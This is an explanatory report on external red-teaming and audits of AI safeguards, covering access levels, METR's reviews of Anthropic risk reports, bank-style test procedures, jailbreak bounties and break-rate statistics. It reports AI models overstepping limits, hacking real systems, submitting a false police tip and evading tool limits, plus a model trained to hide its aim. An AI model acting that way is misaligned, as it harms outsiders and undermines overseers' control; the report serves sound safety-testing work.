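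Giving testers the unprotected version is also dangerous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems while running without their usual restrictions on hacking, which had been removed so that evaluators could measure their ability. A contractor's test environment was unintentionally connected to the internet, while the UK AISI test that went wrong was connected deliberately. In that test, Claude Mythos 5, again running without those safeguards, went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

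Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and then resumed them under new rules. By default, the test environment has no internet access, and testers verify this before every evaluation. They monitor each run live and end it if it leaves its permitted scope. They also confirm beforehand that the task can be solved, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it. This takes time and skill, and a small outside team might reasonably decide that it can't safely hold an unprotected model.

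### Evidence that access changes results

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic experiment on access, called an auditing game. The researchers planted a hidden aim in a model and gave four teams three days to find it. The model aimed to score highly with reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training, even when this made its answers worse. The researchers had taught it about 52 supposed biases in those programs, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate, and had trained it not to reveal what it was doing.

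Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the aim. They searched the data, questioned the model in unusual ways, and used tools that split its internal activity into parts a person can interpret. The fourth team, which could only send the model requests through an interface, did not find the aim.

This is good evidence that access matters, but it doesn't show which kind matters more, because the only team with restricted access lacked both the weights and the training data. The training data also included documents describing the supposed biases, which gave the other teams clues. A real model could pick up a bad aim that nobody had written down.

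The result fitted an argument Casper, Ezell and colleagues had made a year earlier in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). Testers who see only inputs and outputs find only the failures they think to look for, and can't trace a failure to its cause. With the weights, they can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to an input push a model towards failure, and can retrain it briefly to see whether a suppressed ability comes back. The paper also called for "outside-the-box" access to documents, code and the developer's own test results. It predates the long written reasoning of current models and the AI agents that now do much of the searching for failures, so it probably underrates what a tester can learn through an interface today.

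Sometimes preparing to give outsiders access is enough to change a result. Anthropic found its three July incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests with an AI agent. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while collecting material for METR, before METR's testers had done anything. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

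### Proposals for standard levels

Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 would set standard levels or minimums of access, so that results from different tests could be compared.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act, calls for adequate access for evaluators. Its examples include access to a model's internal activity and to the version with the fewest safeguards, which would make the paired comparison possible. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) offers a three-level scale of access, from black-box to white-box.

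*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, grades audits by how much confidence they can justify rather than by the access auditors get. Its four "AI assurance levels" range from a time-limited audit of a particular system to continuous checking that would hold up even if the company were trying to deceive the auditors. The paper recommends the lowest level for frontier developers in general and, before long, the second level for the most advanced. Grading confidence is better than grading access, because a company could grant white-box access for only an afternoon and truthfully advertise it. It is harder to apply, though, since someone has to judge whether the access was enough to support the audit's conclusion.

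Any such standard should specify how much time testers get. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that under President Trump's June 2026 order, participating developers give the government up to 30 days with the most capable models before the first release to selected partners. The order concerns hacking ability, and the threshold a model has to reach is classified. The article objects to having the head of the National Security Agency both set that threshold and decide which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as outside assessors. These centres already have secure buildings and take no money from AI developers, so they would also be sensible places to keep an unprotected model.

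### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators would have the most access. Amodei's September 2026 plan would give these outsiders access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trains its models and how the finished models behave. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. He committed Anthropic to the idea immediately and asked governments to require it of other developers.

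Testers with internal access could catch internal failures, such as the one behind the Hugging Face attack, that testers of a public product would miss.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun work on these terms. EconoTimes reports that METR's six staff have company equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions within categories set in advance, but it also decides what falls into those categories. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. It has promised a proposal by 15 December on how governments could support embedded evaluators.

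Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes METR's first major product from working inside Anthropic, an estimate of how much faster the company now improves its models. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, held about fifteen interviews, and reviewed internal data on computing power, headcount and benchmark scores. They concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. This was auditing more than red-teaming, and it required no attacks. A red team with the same access could learn which safeguards to attack first.

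Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not. A bank supervisor has legal authority, but Anthropic can stop working with METR whenever it likes. METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. Gyges also objects that METR accepts free model use and that its staff have friends at the companies they assess.

Most of these criticisms are fair, and the most serious is that Anthropic can end the evaluators' access. Fixing that would require terms Anthropic can't cancel, and in November Amodei included embedded evaluators among the things he wants a law to require. The evaluators also had too little time. METR's eleven weeks came to about 27 weeks of one person's work, which was enough to answer one question well but far too little to watch a company of that size. More staff would fix that. Gyges goes too far in calling the arrangement a way to evade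 oversight, since METR has published conclusions that Anthropic must have disliked.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that readers would need to see the evidence and debate it themselves even if METR were perfectly independent. A financial auditor can vouch for a company's accounts because accountants agree on what sound accounts look like, but there is no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control.

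METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and say which of them depended on redacted material. But it also wrote that much of that material had several plausible interpretations, and an outside expert can't propose a better one without seeing it.

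### METR's review of October 2026

METR also published a review on 20 October 2026 that shows how much a public safety report can leave out. It covered the part of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend. Anthropic had raised its rating of that risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is.

The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case on eight claims. One is that Anthropic's models probably don't have strong abilities that they conceal. Another is that a model is very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. A third is that monitoring and other controls would probably stop a catastrophe caused by misalignment that Anthropic knows about or that appears only in certain situations. If the claims about ability fail, the report's rating depends on the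 claims about aims and controls.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined this case for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included material missing from the public one, and called their review relatively lightweight. They didn't have employee-like access because Anthropic had engaged them before announcing it. Anthropic kept the right to veto the review or redact any of it, but did neither. After hearing from Anthropic, METR clarified some wording and improved some of its methodology, but changed none of its conclusions.

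Their best guess was that Anthropic had rated the risk correctly and that it was low. They based this mainly on the models not being capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The reassurance is temporary because Anthropic keeps making its models more capable.

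The withheld material mattered most for assessing monitoring. The internal report contained examples, which Anthropic had removed from the public version, that led Jurkovic and colleagues to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful reader of the public report could therefore have agreed with METR that the risk was low while relying on a safeguard that METR trusted less. Although the examples didn't change the overall rating, they changed which parts of the argument could be relied on, and a company deciding what to fix needs that information more than the rating.

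METR had more access in some earlier reviews. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received internal documents and written answers and interviewed staff. For a review of Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, METR (2026) read five passages withheld from the public and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It agreed that the risk was very low, but pointed to minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's own assessment had missed. It also said its confidence rested partly on the model having already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. In October, by contrast, METR could read Anthropic's account of the evidence but couldn't check it against the underlying records.

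Two weeks later METR reviewed another part of the same August report, on the risk from AI speeding up AI research, this time with access to the internal version and much other private data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording of the two versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the internal version, it gave a central estimate of just under two, which it thought was probably too high, but it also considered more than two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the internal version's indicators.

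The two reviews covered different subjects, so the difference between them can't be attributed to access alone. In both, though, the private version was less reassuring than the public one. Redaction doesn't always have this effect. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, and METR said that, apart from marked exceptions, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Every cross-company agreement should require testers to say whether hidden material mattered, since this places very little burden on a company.

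### The case for less access

Companies have good reasons to refuse some of this. Anyone who steals a model's weights has the whole product, and each extra person with access gives thieves another account to break into. Since April 2026, Anthropic has been cutting the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold its weights. Giving weights to outside testers would partly undo that work. Casper and colleagues suggested letting testers run white-box methods on the developer's own computers, through an interface that never releases the weights, or bringing the testers to a secure site. Both options require engineering time from the developer, but they remove much of the risk.

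Developers can also use security as an excuse to deny access. If a developer already trusts hundreds of its own engineers with a system, admitting six vetted outsiders on the same terms adds little risk. A developer that refuses should have to explain why those six are different.

The objection is much stronger when the testers work for a rival. METR quotes Anthropic as saying that its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". If Anthropic keeps such details out of a published report, it won't show them to OpenAI's staff in its office. The same goes for reasoning text, which a rival could train on.

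Reading how a filter works can make testers worse at their job, because they may start to test it the way its engineers do. A company brings in outsiders partly to avoid that. Testers could work without the documents for the first few days and read them afterwards.

A rival's access could sensibly stop at higher query limits, descriptions of the safeguards, and use of the model with and without them on the owner's computers. That is enough to find out whether the safeguards work. A body with no model to sell, such as UK AISI or METR, could read the model's reasoning text, do any work inside the company, and give the rival's testers a short list of what to attack. The hardest decision is who should test the version without safeguards. A rival's staff know better than most how to get the best out of it, but a few thousand of its answers on hacking or biology would be worth stealing, so the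 owner may prefer to have a government institute test that version.

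## Running a test of another company's safeguards

Two teams with the same permission and access can attack the same chatbot and report opposite results, because one counts a vague answer as a successful attack and the other doesn't, or because one stops after a day. AI developers have not agreed on a procedure that would prevent this. Banks in the European Union have one, and it covers most of what an AI test would need.

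### How European banks arrange attacks on themselves

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) makes the most important banks pay skilled attackers to break into their real systems. They must do this at least every three years, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB publishes TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide under DORA* (2025). The European Central Bank (ECB) published TIBER-EU, a manual for such tests, in 2018 and updated it in January 2025. More detailed legal rules followed that June, according to the ECB's guide for banks (2025).

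The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) divides a test of a bank into preparation, testing and closure. Preparation lasts up to six months. The bank chooses the functions it most needs to keep running and sets at least one "flag", a goal for the attackers such as altering data, for each system that supports them. It then hires an intelligence firm to work out who would attack the bank, and a red team to imitate those attackers. The red team attacks for at least 12 weeks. Only a small "control team" inside the bank knows about the test, so its defenders treat any attack they notice as real.

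In the closure phase, the attackers and defenders each write a report and review the attack together step by step, and the bank draws up a repair plan. A test manager from the supervising authority follows the whole process and can refuse to recognise the test if anyone cheats. There is no pass or fail grade, and the authority attests only that the bank ran the test properly, so the result is hard to use as an advertisement.

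The full process takes more than a year, by which time an AI developer would have replaced the model. But the same order of steps would work well for testing AI safeguards.

| Step | In a test of AI safeguards | Closest part of TIBER-EU |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the harm and the attacker | One harm and one kind of attacker per scenario | At least three scenarios, mostly based on real attackers |
| Choose the target | The public product or the company's internal systems | Live systems behind the bank's critical functions |
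| Define a break | A written standard for which answers or actions count | Flags |
| Fix the budget | People, hours, attempts and computing | At least 12 weeks of attacks |
| Contain the test | A sealed environment, live monitoring and someone who can stop it | A risk assessment; the control team can halt the test at any time |
| Attack in rounds | More information and help in each round | Planned stages, with logged help |
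| Grade the results | Judges who don't know whose model they are grading | Reports from both sides, which the test manager checks |
| Retest after repair | Old attacks repeated, and new ones tried | A repair plan; the next full test may be three years away |

### Choosing the harm, the attacker and the target

Results vary a lot with the type of harm. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the contest company Gray Swan, puts the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 1.4%, compared with 2.9% for biological weapons. A tester who measured only chemistry and assumed that biology was similar would have underestimated the biological weapons rate by about half.

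The scenario should also state the attacker's skill, money, time and number of accounts. A filter that stops a curious amateur with one account and a free weekend may barely slow a criminal group with fifty stolen accounts. If the test covers an AI agent, the attacker may have no account and instead control a web page that the agent reads.

In TIBER-EU, the intelligence firm proposes the scenarios and the bank selects from them, with advice from the red team. Separating scenario writing from testing would be even more useful between rivals, because their testers tend to reuse tests they already have. A government institute could base the scenarios on real misuse that developers and police have seen. TIBER-EU allows one scenario per test that isn't based on known attackers. An AI test should probably allow more, because the record of real AI misuse is still limited.

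Testers of a public product have to decide whether to test only the model and its filters or also the staff who review suspicious accounts. For a test of the filters, accounts exempt from bans save time. To find out whether it would catch an attacker, the company has to keep the test secret from those staff, as the banks do. When the staff ban a tester, the control team records how long it took and supplies a new account. This would fill the largest gap in the 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic, and it would be easy to arrange because the contract can authorise the testing without the whole safety department knowing about it.

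Internal systems need a different test. Alan Chan, one of the research fellows who criticised the lack of internal safeguards, told reporters that developers' published evaluations may not have reflected where they had actually used their models, Gioino reports. OpenAI's monitoring had also failed to flag what its agents were doing in the Hugging Face attack, and jailbreaking the public chatbot would not test that monitoring. Testers could instead have an agent simulate an escape inside a sealed copy of the company's systems and time how long the monitoring software and staff take to respond. An embedded evaluator is better placed than a rival to run this test.

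### Defining a break

The testers and the owner should agree in writing on what counts as a break before anyone attacks, because both will be tempted to adjust the definition once they have seen the results. They need to settle how useful an answer has to be to count, and whether the attack must work every time or only once. They also need a rule for an answer that a filter cut off partway, and for a full answer that got the account banned an hour later.

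Anthropic's tests of its classifiers show how much the definition of a successful jailbreak matters. The Decoder (2025) reports that in the first bounty, 183 people spent roughly 3,000 hours over two months trying to get Claude 3.5 to answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all ten, and nobody found one. Willison was disappointed with that goal because a jailbreak that worked on only some questions would still have revealed a worrying gap.

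He had a point, although Anthropic's stricter standard also made sense. Somebody building a weapon needs many answers, and having to find a new method for each one would slow them down. A test can report both how many questions attackers got answered overall and the most they got answered with any single method.

The version that survived the bounty also refused too many harmless requests to be practical in a product. Anthropic put a more lenient version online from 3 to 10 February 2025, with eight questions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats, and Anthropic estimated the effort at about 3,700 hours. Four teams shared $55,000 for getting through with a universal or nearly universal jailbreak, or with several different ones.

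The two tests took a similar number of hours of work but had opposite headline results. They aren't directly comparable, because the classifiers, questions and participants all differed. If Anthropic had stopped after the bounty, it would have had a perfect record for a filter it couldn't sell. A developer can get a perfect score by blocking everything, so the definition of success needs to limit how many harmless requests the safeguards may refuse, and testers need to send many harmless requests to check that limit.

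Later results were better for Anthropic. It ran another invitation-only bounty in May 2025, with a top prize of $25,000. In January 2026 it reported that testers had spent about 1,700 hours and made about 198,000 attempts to break a newer, cheaper design, and had found one serious vulnerability.

### Fixing the budget

If testers make 300 attempts and none works, the chance of a break could still be well above zero. If each attempt had a 1% chance of working, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true chance is below about 1% per attempt, provided the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the next.

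If every attempt to break the safeguards fails, the upper limit on the chance of a break is roughly three divided by the number of attempts. Showing that the chance is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 attempts that all fail. A single break in 300 attempts raises the upper limit from about 1% to about 1.6%.

Even a 1% success rate per attempt is not very reassuring. An attacker would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in about 70 attempts, which would take an afternoon.

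Testers should fix the number of attempts in advance. Otherwise, a friendly team could stop after a long run of failed attacks, and a hostile one could continue until an attack succeeds. They should also fix the hours and the number of people, because the number of attempts is a poor measure of effort. An AI agent can send 300 variations of a request in the time a skilled person spends thinking about the first. The 183 participants in Anthropic's first bounty together put in the equivalent of about a year and a half of full-time work by one person, but that was only around 16 hours each. A few specialists working for months might have found something that no participant had time to find.

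### Keeping the test away from outsiders

A test can harm people who have nothing to do with either company. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models taking unintended actions on real websites. In one kind of case, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In others, it submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required payment or an access token, or got around limits on its own web-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies.

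In one case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carrying them out. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, and Claude submitted an invented tip through its form. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October. The police then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded to them.

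Anthropic said all these cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the July incidents in which Claude had broken into other companies' systems. That seems fair. But the Philadelphia exercise did not involve hacking, and nobody was attacking the model. A red-team test, with some safeguards off and someone deliberately provoking the agent, could easily cause more harm.

The instructions were part of the problem. They told Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Any list of forbidden actions will have gaps. A short list of permitted sites and actions is safer, because leaving out something harmless only delays the testers a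 little.

Instructions also have to stay valid when the set-up fails. In the four hacking-test incidents that Anthropic examined in September, evaluators had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic suspects some of the models explained away the evidence that the systems they were attacking were real. One fictional target also shared its name with a real website, which added to the problem. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because that instruction still applies if someone misconfigures the network.

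Anthropic recommends having the model try to break out of its test environment before the main test, ideally with a second environment around the first. People should supervise the attempt closely, and the model should be told to stop and report if it gets out. A short pilot of the main test is also worthwhile. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 exceeded its task in 9 of 43 runs of UK AISI's hacking test. At that rate, ten closely watched pilot runs would have had about a 90% chance of revealing the problem before the other runs began.

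During the test, software should check each action before it takes effect, and a named person should be able to stop the test. Anthropic built a classifier for its own hacking tests that blocks an attempted escape, ends the task and alerts a human. Kahn reports that Gray Swan uses simulated environments and has outsiders try to break out of them. Gray Swan's contest rules require a human to operate each agent, and anyone caught ignoring a misbehaving agent loses the right to compete. TIBER-EU's clean-up rules include "kill switches" for the attackers' tools, tied to the scope and date of the test. AI testers could set their agents' access to expire in the same way.

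Someone should read the logs every day, and the test plan should specify who will notify affected outsiders and how soon. Notifying them within a day of discovery seems reasonable. Philadelphia's police called the delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable", and the delay would have been much worse if a detective had spent those weeks investigating the tip.

Anthropic had switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations by the time it published the October report, and it planned to keep it off until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This makes tests less realistic, especially for agents that work mainly on the web, and a model may recognise a copied website as fake. It makes almost no difference to most tests of a chatbot's filters, because the chatbot doesn't need the web to give a dangerous answer.

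### Attacking in rounds

Testers should start with what a real attacker would know and get more help as they go. They might have only an ordinary account in an early round and receive descriptions of the safeguards in the next. If an obstacle then holds them up, they may need help getting past it, which TIBER-EU calls a "leg-up". For example, if the red team can't get into a bank's network in time, the control team may let them in, because a real attacker could have kept trying for months. The control team then logs that it did so. In an AI test, the leg-up might be an account that has already passed the identity check.

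TIBER-EU doesn't allow the control team to switch off a security control as a leg-up, but AI testers have a good reason to do so. If an input filter stops nearly every attack, testers can't find out whether the output filter works, and the company will want to know that before someone gets past the input filter. The testers should separately report any results they get with a control switched off, because customers never use the product that way.

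The owner should leave the system unchanged during a round. If it patches the filter partway through, the attempts before and after the patch test different products. A bank may repair a critical flaw during a TIBER-EU test after consulting the test manager, and an AI company should be free to do the same. The testers would then restart their count.

The record should give the round in which each break happened, because safeguards that hold until the testers read the design documents are much stronger than ones that fail on the first morning.

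### Grading and retesting

The people who judge the answers should not have attacked or built the model. Ideally, they also shouldn't know which company's model wrote an answer or whether its safeguards were on. In 2025, OpenAI's automatic grader misjudged Claude's refusals more often than those of OpenAI's own models, and human judges can be biased by loyalty as well as habit.

Deleting the company's name isn't enough to blind the judges, because people who read a lot of chatbot answers learn to recognise each model's style. Testers can make the source harder to guess by mixing in answers from the unprotected version and from other companies' models. They can also include answers that an expert has already graded, and check whether a judge fails a harmless one or passes a dangerous one, to learn how far to trust that judge's other grades. Two judges should grade each answer separately, with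 a third to settle disagreements, and the testers should report how often the two disagreed. For biological or chemical weapons, it may be hard to find three people who are qualified, independent and allowed to read the material.

In one of its contests, Gray Swan accepted an attack only if it worked in all of several test cases, which excluded lucky single successes. About 7% of submissions met the standard. Contestants could see the judges' criteria and feedback, which was fair to people competing for money but gives them a reason to tailor their attacks to the judges. In a private test, attackers can work without that feedback until the round ends.

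Once the owner has repaired a flaw, the testers should repeat the old attack many times. Models answer with some randomness, so even if the repair did nothing, an attack that used to work one time in five would have about an 11% chance of failing ten times in a row and about a 0.1% chance of failing thirty times in a row.

Repeating the attack only shows that the owner has blocked that attack. Someone who hasn't seen the repair should also spend a few hours looking for variations, because the quickest fix is often to block the exact wording in the report. The testers should then send the harmless requests again, in case the repair also blocks ordinary chemistry questions. TIBER-EU is weaker on this point because its process ends with a repair plan and an attestation. Tests can be up to three years apart, so a bank could have a poor repair in place for years.

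### Open contests and a public scoreboard

Contests skip several of these steps so that far more people can take part as attackers. The first big one took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, with support from the White House. More than 2,000 people attacked models from eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each had 50 minutes at a laptop. The contest was good publicity for red-teaming and got competitors to submit to the same test, but it revealed little about what a patient attacker could do.

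Contests have since become longer and better paid. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan and UK AISI ran a month-long contest to make AI agents misbehave in 44 specific ways. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts on 22 models, of which 62,000, or about one in 29, succeeded. Prizes totalled $171,800. The organisers kept the models' names secret during the contest so that contestants couldn't favour or target a particular company. The Decoder reports that success rates ranged from 1.5% to 6.7% depending on the model, with Claude models the most robust. It also reports that methods that worked on the most secure models often worked on other companies' models, which is good evidence for pooling what testers find.

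In another Gray Swan contest, over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 frontier models. At least one attempt succeeded against each model, according to NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI.

Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform, the Arena, in October 2026 and released new attack scenarios each week until early November. Its tracker now lists 78 model reports and 17 benchmarks. Gray Swan keeps the test questions private so developers can't train on them, and says it publishes every result. In a contest that ended on 27 November, contestants broke OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra in 0.3% of attempts and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 11.4%.

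Gray Swan also sells security services to the companies it ranks. It helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release, and some of them sponsor its prizes. Gray Swan's sales page *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship* offers developers findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". The tracker's 2 December update includes a version of Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", apparently protected by one of Gray Swan's products.

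None of this shows that the scores are wrong. Gray Swan has a published independence policy, and it would lose much of its value to customers if somebody caught it inflating their scores. But the test questions have to be private so that developers can't train on them, and this also means outsiders can't check the scores. A simple remedy would be to let a body with no customers among the developers, such as UK AISI, rerun a random sample of the tests each year.

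### What a break rate means for a real attacker

The tracker's headline figures give the chance of a break in one attempt, but attackers usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one break in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, at 5.7% per attempt on chemical misuse, has about a 44% chance of being broken at least once in ten attempts. For GPT-6.2 Astra, at 1.4% per attempt, the chance is about 13%.

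| Chance per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 50 attempts | Within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 3% | 14% | 26% |
| 1.4% | 13% | 51% | 76% |
| 5.7% | 44% | 95% | over 99% |

The difference between 1.4% and 5.7% matters when an attacker gives up after a few tries. Both models will probably fail against someone willing to try 100 times unless the company bans the account first, which is a strong reason to test the bans as well as the filters.

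Real attempts are not independent, however, because attackers learn from failure. If each failure raised the next attempt's chance of success by a fifth, an attacker starting at 1.4% would succeed within ten attempts about 31% of the time instead of 13%. Once an attack works, the attacker can reuse it or post it online, and anyone who copies it can then expect to succeed as often as that attack does.

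The number of failed attempts can also overstate the evidence that a safeguard works. If a team's 300 failed attempts were thirty rewordings of each of ten ideas, the team has good evidence about those ten ideas and very little about an eleventh. If it counts ideas instead of attempts, it has ten failures, which give a 95% upper limit of about 26% on the chance that the next idea works. Testers should report how many distinct ideas they tried, even though deciding what counts as distinct takes some judgement.

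Attackers also differ in skill. One set of contest totals on Gray Swan's tracker covers 4,508 people who sent 5.7 million messages, an average of more than 1,200 each, and achieved a break with 2.8% of them. If all the messages had been equally likely to work, almost anyone who sent that many would have found a break, yet only 1,179 people did. Many of the others presumably quit early, but skill probably explains much of the difference. The table therefore understates how well the safeguards hold up against most people and overstates how well they hold up against the best attackers.

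The success rate also depends on what counts as an attempt. Those totals count every user message, so a jailbreak that takes a conversation of twenty messages appears as one break in twenty attempts. On a benchmark that counted the whole conversation as one attempt, the same attack would score 100%. Two companies comparing results need to use the same unit. They would learn more from the time each tester took to find a first break, with testers who never found one included, than from either percentage.

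## Whether outside teams find what inside teams miss

Outside teams have found serious flaws that AI companies missed in their own testing. In the clearest case, in July 2025, CAISI found two such flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and acts for its user, even though OpenAI had already tested it. Few other published cases are as clear, because companies rarely disclose which flaws they already knew about. There is also no good measurement of how much more outsiders find than a company's own testers would if given more time.

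### What would count as proof

To prove that they find what inside teams miss, outside teams would have to find a serious flaw that the company didn't know about, even though it had already looked for flaws of that kind.

A flaw is serious if someone could use it to do substantial harm, or if knowing about it would change a decision such as whether to release the model. If flaws didn't have to be serious to count, outside teams would nearly always find something inside teams had missed, since any new tester can get an odd answer nobody has seen before.

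After a test, it is hard to establish whether the company already knew about a flaw, because it can say that it did. The company could settle this by giving a third party a dated list of known flaws before the test. Without such a list, its response is a rough guide. If it rebuilds a safeguard after reading an outside report, it probably hadn't understood the problem before.

For a flaw to count as one that insiders missed, the company must also have had a fair chance to find it. Testers who examine a half-built filter will report faults that its engineers might have found a week later. Those reports speed up the work, but they aren't evidence that outsiders notice things insiders overlook.

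The 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic does not meet this standard, because OpenAI named no flaw it first learned about from Anthropic. Tests by government institutes come closer to meeting it.

### Government tests of OpenAI and Anthropic

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of how CAISI and UK AISI had attacked their safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two separate projects, while Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a longer project involving both institutes.

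| | CAISI on ChatGPT Agent | UK AISI on OpenAI's biological safeguards | Both institutes on Anthropic's classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Work in July 2025 | May to August 2025, with roughly weekly meetings | About a year, with daily contact at critical times |
| Access | Early access, then the released product | Prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, internal policies and the reasoning of monitoring models; OpenAI switched off account bans and some safeguards | Prototypes, models with anything from no safeguards to all of them, design documents, known flaws and live classifier scores |
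| Flaws | Two | More than a dozen reports | Five examples, no total |
| Repairs | Both fixed within one business day | Changes to the product, to enforcement and to classifiers | Patches and one redesign; work on the newest jailbreak was continuing |

CAISI's result meets the standard. Under certain conditions, the two flaws would have let a skilled attacker take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI had tested the product's security itself, and it called the flaws novel.

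CAISI's testers at first thought that OpenAI's other protections made both flaws useless to an attacker. They changed their minds only after further analysis that drew on conventional hacking as well as AI security. A team with only one of those skills could easily have stopped too early. That may have happened inside OpenAI, though the company hasn't said so.

Not every outside team found much. VentureBeat reported that FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, spent 40 hours testing the same product and found only three partial vulnerabilities. FAR.AI also criticised the design for relying heavily on monitoring, which it considered a potential single point of failure. Such criticism can be more useful than another jailbreak, but it is much harder to count.

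UK AISI submitted a dozen or more reports of flaws in OpenAI's biological safeguards, which also went through more than 5,000 hours of other testing by insiders and outsiders. The significance of that number is hard to judge because OpenAI didn't disclose how many of the flaws were serious or how many it already knew about. Much of the work was on prototypes that OpenAI strengthened between rounds, so some of the flaws might never have reached a customer. The most persuasive findings came from testing the whole product, which exposed configuration mistakes that engineers can miss when they each test their own part.

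OpenAI also pointed out that real attackers, without UK AISI's access, would have found some of these failures much harder to reach. By the end, UK AISI needed sophisticated techniques to defeat the full system, and it set off many warnings while developing them. A real attacker would probably have lost their account before succeeding. UK AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger.

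The tests at Anthropic produced at least one finding that probably meets the standard. The government testers developed a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards to address the underlying weakness instead of patching that one attack. Anthropic had certainly been looking for flaws already, since it had also been paying bounty hunters to attack its classifiers. And because the testers had Anthropic's records of known flaws, they were less likely to report an old one as new. However, Anthropic says the testers found flaws both before and after deployment but doesn't say when they found this one, so it may have affected only an early prototype.

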